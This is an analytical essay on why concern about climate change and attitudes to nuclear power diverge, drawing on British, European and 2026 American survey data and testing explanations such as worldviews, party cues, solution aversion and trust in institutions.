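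An example with invented figures shows how both results can be true. Suppose that among 100 people worried about climate change, 25 like nuclear power, 35 dislike it but would accept it as a last resort, and 40 reject it. Among 100 unworried people, the numbers are 40, 10 and 50. In a survey that asks only whether people like nuclear power, support is higher among the unworried, by 40 to 25. If the survey also counts reluctant supporters, support is higher among the worried, by 60 to 50. Some of this reversal comes from the second question itself, because people who don't worry about climate change have little reason to accept a reactor to limit it.

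In *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Britain*, a talk given two months after the Fukushima accident, Pidgeon (2011) described reluctant support for nuclear power as fragile. British opinion soon recovered, so this support was less fragile than he expected, but reluctant supporters may still withdraw it when a better option appears.

### What people would rather build

Opposing reactors is consistent with wanting to limit climate change if people expect other measures to be enough, and in 2005 many Britons did. At equal cost, 77% would have preferred renewable energy and 8% nuclear power. Allowed to choose up to three ways of tackling climate change, 69% chose changes in behaviour, 68% renewables and only 14% expanding nuclear power.

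In the same survey, 78% agreed that promoting renewables was a better way of tackling climate change than nuclear power, and 48% agreed that Britain needed nuclear power because renewables alone could not meet its needs. The two figures add up to 126%, so at least 26% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, because a person can prefer renewables and still think nuclear power is needed to meet the remaining demand.

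The share of people with a favourable opinion of wind power fell from 82% in 2005 to 64% in 2013, and the share who thought renewables were a better way to tackle climate change than nuclear power fell from 78% to 61%. Some of the growing tolerance of nuclear power may reflect doubts about renewables.

### American opinion in 2026

The American polls of 2026 break down results by party, or by whether people call themselves environmentalists. Both are rough substitutes for asking about climate worry, although Democrats worry far more about the climate than Republicans. In March, Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 adults by telephone whether the country should put more, less or the same emphasis on producing energy from six sources. The table shows the share who wanted more emphasis on each.

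| Source | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 35% | 70% | 88% |
| Wind | 23% | 53% | 83% |
| Nuclear power | 50% | 49% | 41% |
| Natural gas | 62% | 41% | 29% |
| Oil | 59% | 31% | 18% |
| Coal | 43% | 21% | 10% |

Democrats and Republicans both rank nuclear power third among energy sources. Democrats put it behind solar and wind but ahead of every fossil fuel, as one would expect from people who want to cut emissions, preferably with renewables. Republicans put it behind gas and oil but ahead of solar and wind, so protecting the climate is probably not their main reason for liking it.

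The parties differ by only nine points on nuclear power, compared with 60 on wind. Each party accounts for only a few hundred respondents, so some of the nine points may be due to chance. Gallup's article on the poll, *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (Brenan, 2026), counts independents with the party they lean towards, which gives 52% for Republicans and 42% for Democrats. The Democratic figure has risen by 10 points since 2021, according to *Popularity of nuclear power up, wind/solar down*, a blog post from the conservative think tank American Experiment.

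Americans' views on nuclear power differ more by gender than by party. Among men, 61% wanted more emphasis on it, compared with 31% of women. Among households earning at least $100,000, 58% were in favour, compared with 35% of those earning less than $50,000.

Gallup also asked people about building a nuclear plant in their own area. It found that 56% of Republicans were in favour, compared with 44% of independents and 41% of Democrats, while 42% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were strongly opposed.

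ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) describes a survey of 1,133 adults by ecoAmerica, a non-profit that campaigns for action on climate change. It found that 58% supported nuclear power, including 67% of Republicans. When the question asked how important it was to use nuclear energy "together with wind and solar" to provide affordable electricity, 81% called it important, and the parties' supporters agreed almost exactly, at 84% each. Someone who likes only the wind and solar part has no way to say so, which makes 58% the better guide to support for reactors.

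The survey's more specific questions also showed little difference between the parties. Among Republicans, 78% supported converting retired coal plants into nuclear ones and 68% wanted more spending on research into new reactors, compared with 74% and 64% of Democrats. Support for both was lowest among independents, at 70% and 58%. Even so, 73% of all respondents worried about health and safety, and 72% worried about waste.

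American environmentalists appear to be among nuclear power's strongest supporters, the opposite of what the European research would suggest. In Bisconti's May survey, 19% of Americans said they definitely thought of themselves as environmentalists. Of these, 85% favoured nuclear energy and 49% strongly favoured it, compared with 77% and 30% of the public (Bisconti 2026, *Environmentalists’ Opinions on Nuclear Energy*). The 44% who said "maybe" had much the same views as everyone else.

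Bisconti, whose firm has ties to the nuclear industry, does not name a funder for this analysis. The definite environmentalists number only about 190, and they are more often men and more educated than other Americans. They were also more likely to connect nuclear energy "a lot" with good jobs, affordability and efficiency, so they may like nuclear power for many reasons, or they may tend to choose the strongest answer to any question. The label is also a poor guide to politics, because 22% of Trump voters and 21% of Harris voters chose it. An analysis of how much these respondents worry about climate change would make a better comparison with the European surveys.

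Bisconti Research concludes from the May survey that opinions on nuclear energy are no longer polarised, because fewer than 10% of any demographic group strongly opposed it. Gallup found that 34% of Americans strongly opposed a plant near their home. Both results can be correct, since many people who tolerate reactors in general don't want one nearby.

### Testing the explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might worry about the climate but dislike reactors, or like reactors but not worry about the climate. The table shows what each reason implies.

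| Explanation | People worried about the climate | People who are not worried |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural worldviews | Suspect industry, so fear reactors too | Admire industry, so see little danger in either |
| Party cues | Copy their party's view of reactors and change when it does | Do the same with their own party |
| Solution aversion | Play down climate change if reactors are the remedy | Take climate change more seriously if reactors are the remedy |
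| Concern for nature | Fear harm from both | Are calm about both |
| False beliefs about emissions | Oppose reactors because they think reactors warm the planet | Would not care about the emissions either way |
| Trust in different institutions | Believe the groups that warn about both | Believe the companies that reassure them about both |

#### Worldviews

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues classify people by whether they prefer a ranked or an equal society, and by whether they think individuals or the community should provide for people's needs. Egalitarian, community-minded people tend to suspect big companies, so they readily believe that industry is warming the planet and that nuclear reactors are unsafe. People who value rank and self-reliance resist both ideas, because accepting them would justify controls on businesses they admire.

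In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman reported an experiment in which Americans judged whether a scientist with excellent credentials was an expert. When the scientist called climate change an established danger, people who valued rank and self-reliance were more than 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian, community-minded people to consider the scientist an expert. When the scientist called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarian group was more than 50 points less likely to do so. A scientist's view of nuclear waste had a similar effect on these judgments. This is good evidence that people's values influence whom they treat as an expert.

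Worldviews can explain why the same people often fear both nuclear power and climate change, but they probably change too slowly to explain why Democrats' support for nuclear power rose by 10 points in five years. In the four European countries, Sonnberger and colleagues still found a link between climate worry and dislike of reactors when they compared people with similar politics, although a left–right scale is only a rough measure of worldview.

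#### Party cues

Voters may copy their party's position instead of working out their own. Geoffrey Cohen showed in 2003 that American students judged a welfare policy mostly by which party they thought supported it, even when the policy clashed with their usual views. If voters do the same on energy, they should disagree most where party leaders disagree.

American opinion fits well with the idea that voters follow their party's leaders. Joe Biden signed tax credits for nuclear plants in 2022, Donald Trump ordered a large expansion of nuclear power in 2025, and the two parties' voters now hold similar views of it. Trump has attacked wind power, on which the parties' voters are furthest apart. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who want the government to encourage wind and solar production has fallen by seven points since 2022, while support for more nuclear power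 has risen slightly. Republicans' views of wind and solar power have changed more than Democrats' views, which have stayed fairly stable. But politicians also follow their voters, so the pattern does not prove that leaders caused the change.

Finland's Green party dropped its opposition to nuclear power in May 2022. Finnish Energy's *Opinions on nuclear power in 2025* (2025), an industry association poll, shows that the share of Finns with a negative view of nuclear power fell from 16% in April 2021 to 11% in April 2022 and 6% in April 2023. It was 9% in 2025. About half of the fall between 2021 and 2023 came before the Greens' decision, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made energy security a pressing concern. The Greens may have helped to change public opinion, but they were also responding to it.

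Norwegian attitudes are harder to explain by party cues. Sonnberger and colleagues describe Norway as having no national debate about nuclear energy, so its parties gave voters few cues. Yet Norwegians who worried about the climate still disliked reactors.

#### Solution aversion

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed in 2014 that people deny a problem when they dislike its remedy, and called this solution aversion. In one of their experiments, Republicans read a scientist's statement that global temperatures would rise during this century. The forecast was accepted by 22% when the proposed remedy was government regulation and by 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' belief did not depend on the remedy.

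In an earlier experiment, published in 2007, Kahan and colleagues had participants read a news article about a scientific report on global warming. Both versions of the report gave the same facts about warming, but one recommended tighter pollution controls and the other more nuclear power. Participants who valued rank or self-reliance were less inclined to dismiss those facts when the report recommended nuclear power. This is the best evidence that proposing nuclear power can make unworried people take climate change more seriously, though neither experiment tested whether the effect lasts.

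Solution aversion also implies that worried people who dislike reactors will play down climate change when someone presents nuclear power as the answer. The 2005 British experiment found no sign of this. In it, 35% of people thought nuclear power riskier than climate change, whether or not they had heard the argument that reactors would help. Worried people can more easily argue that renewables would work better. Solution aversion therefore explains the views of people who doubt climate change better than those of people who fear it.

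#### Concern for nature

People who care strongly about the natural world may fear both carbon dioxide and radioactive waste because of that concern. In Britain in 2005, 80% of people were concerned about radioactive waste, almost as many as were concerned about climate change and far more than were concerned about nuclear power itself. If so, the link between climate worry and dislike of reactors should be weaker among people with the same level of general environmental concern. Spence and colleagues found that general environmental concern explained part of the link.

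Concern about nuclear power and concern about climate change may go together partly because some people worry more about hazards in general. In the ratings collected by Pauer and colleagues, differences between participants accounted for 15.9% of the variation in perceived risk across all 33 hazards. Someone who worries more in general would rate both risks higher, regardless of their views about nature.

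Concern for nature does not always lead people to oppose nuclear power. Some environmentalists campaign for it because it protects the climate and uses little land. Bisconti's American respondents may include people like them. In Whitfield and colleagues' American survey, worry about global environmental problems did not predict attitudes to nuclear power.

#### False beliefs about emissions

In 2005, 39% of Britons agreed that nuclear power causes climate change, compared with 64% for coal and 5% for wind power. The low figure for wind shows that a habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out cannot fully explain the result. But when interviewers asked people who believed in climate change to name its causes in their own words, only 5% mentioned nuclear power. Many of the 39% may have agreed because they thought of reactors as dirty, as the affect heuristic predicts, rather than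 because they had a definite belief about carbon dioxide.

A mistaken belief of this kind is common even where nuclear power is popular. In a 2019 poll by the French firm BVA, funded by the French nuclear fuel company Orano, 69% of respondents thought that nuclear power contributed to climate change. Opposition to building nuclear plants in France fell sharply over the next few years, more likely because people worried about gas supplies than because they suddenly knew more about nuclear power.

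If false beliefs were the main obstacle to support for nuclear power, telling people the truth should win over those who worry about the climate but not others. In the 2005 experiment, interviewers told people that nuclear stations emit no carbon dioxide when generating electricity. This had little effect, but the interviewers also gave the argument for renewables, and the published figures do not separate worried from unworried people. A better test would correct the false belief only among people who held it, without adding a counter-argument.

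#### Trust in different institutions

Worried people may also trust different institutions from everyone else. Vainio, Paloniemi and Varho (2017), in *Weighing the Risks of Nuclear Energy and Climate Change*, asked 967 Finns how much they trusted several sources of information, how much they worried about the climate and about reactors, and whether nuclear energy was an acceptable way to limit climate change. Trust related differently to these judgments depending on the source.

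Trust in scientists should make people's attitudes to nuclear power and climate change fit together. In 2014 the Pew Research Center surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society. It found that 87% said human activity was the main cause of climate change, and 65% favoured building more nuclear plants. Among the public, the figures were 50% and 45%. People who adopted scientists' opinions on both subjects would worry more about the climate and view nuclear power more favourably. Since worry about the climate usually goes with dislike of nuclear power, many worried people must get their view of nuclear power from a source other than scientists.

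Environmental groups are a likely source of the link between concern about climate change and opposition to nuclear power. Sonnberger and colleagues note that most of the prominent groups in Europe, along with green parties, still oppose nuclear power. People who trust these groups hear warnings about both dangers, while people who trust energy companies hear reassurance about both. Whitfield and colleagues found that trust in environmental institutions did not predict Americans' attitudes to nuclear power, which counts against this explanation, but their survey dates from 1997.

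Trust also cannot explain why British opinion became more favourable to nuclear power. The share of people who felt confident that the government adequately regulated nuclear power was 33% in both 2005 and 2013. Over the same period, opposition to nuclear power fell from 37% to 29%, and the share who thought it posed risks to people in Britain fell from about 73% to 55%.

Governments that promote reactors as a climate policy may need a different kind of trust. In 2005, 41% of Britons thought the government was too influenced by the nuclear industry, and 52% thought climate change would happen however Britain generated its electricity. People who hold both views can sincerely say they would accept a reactor if it helped the climate, while opposing the one the government wants to build.
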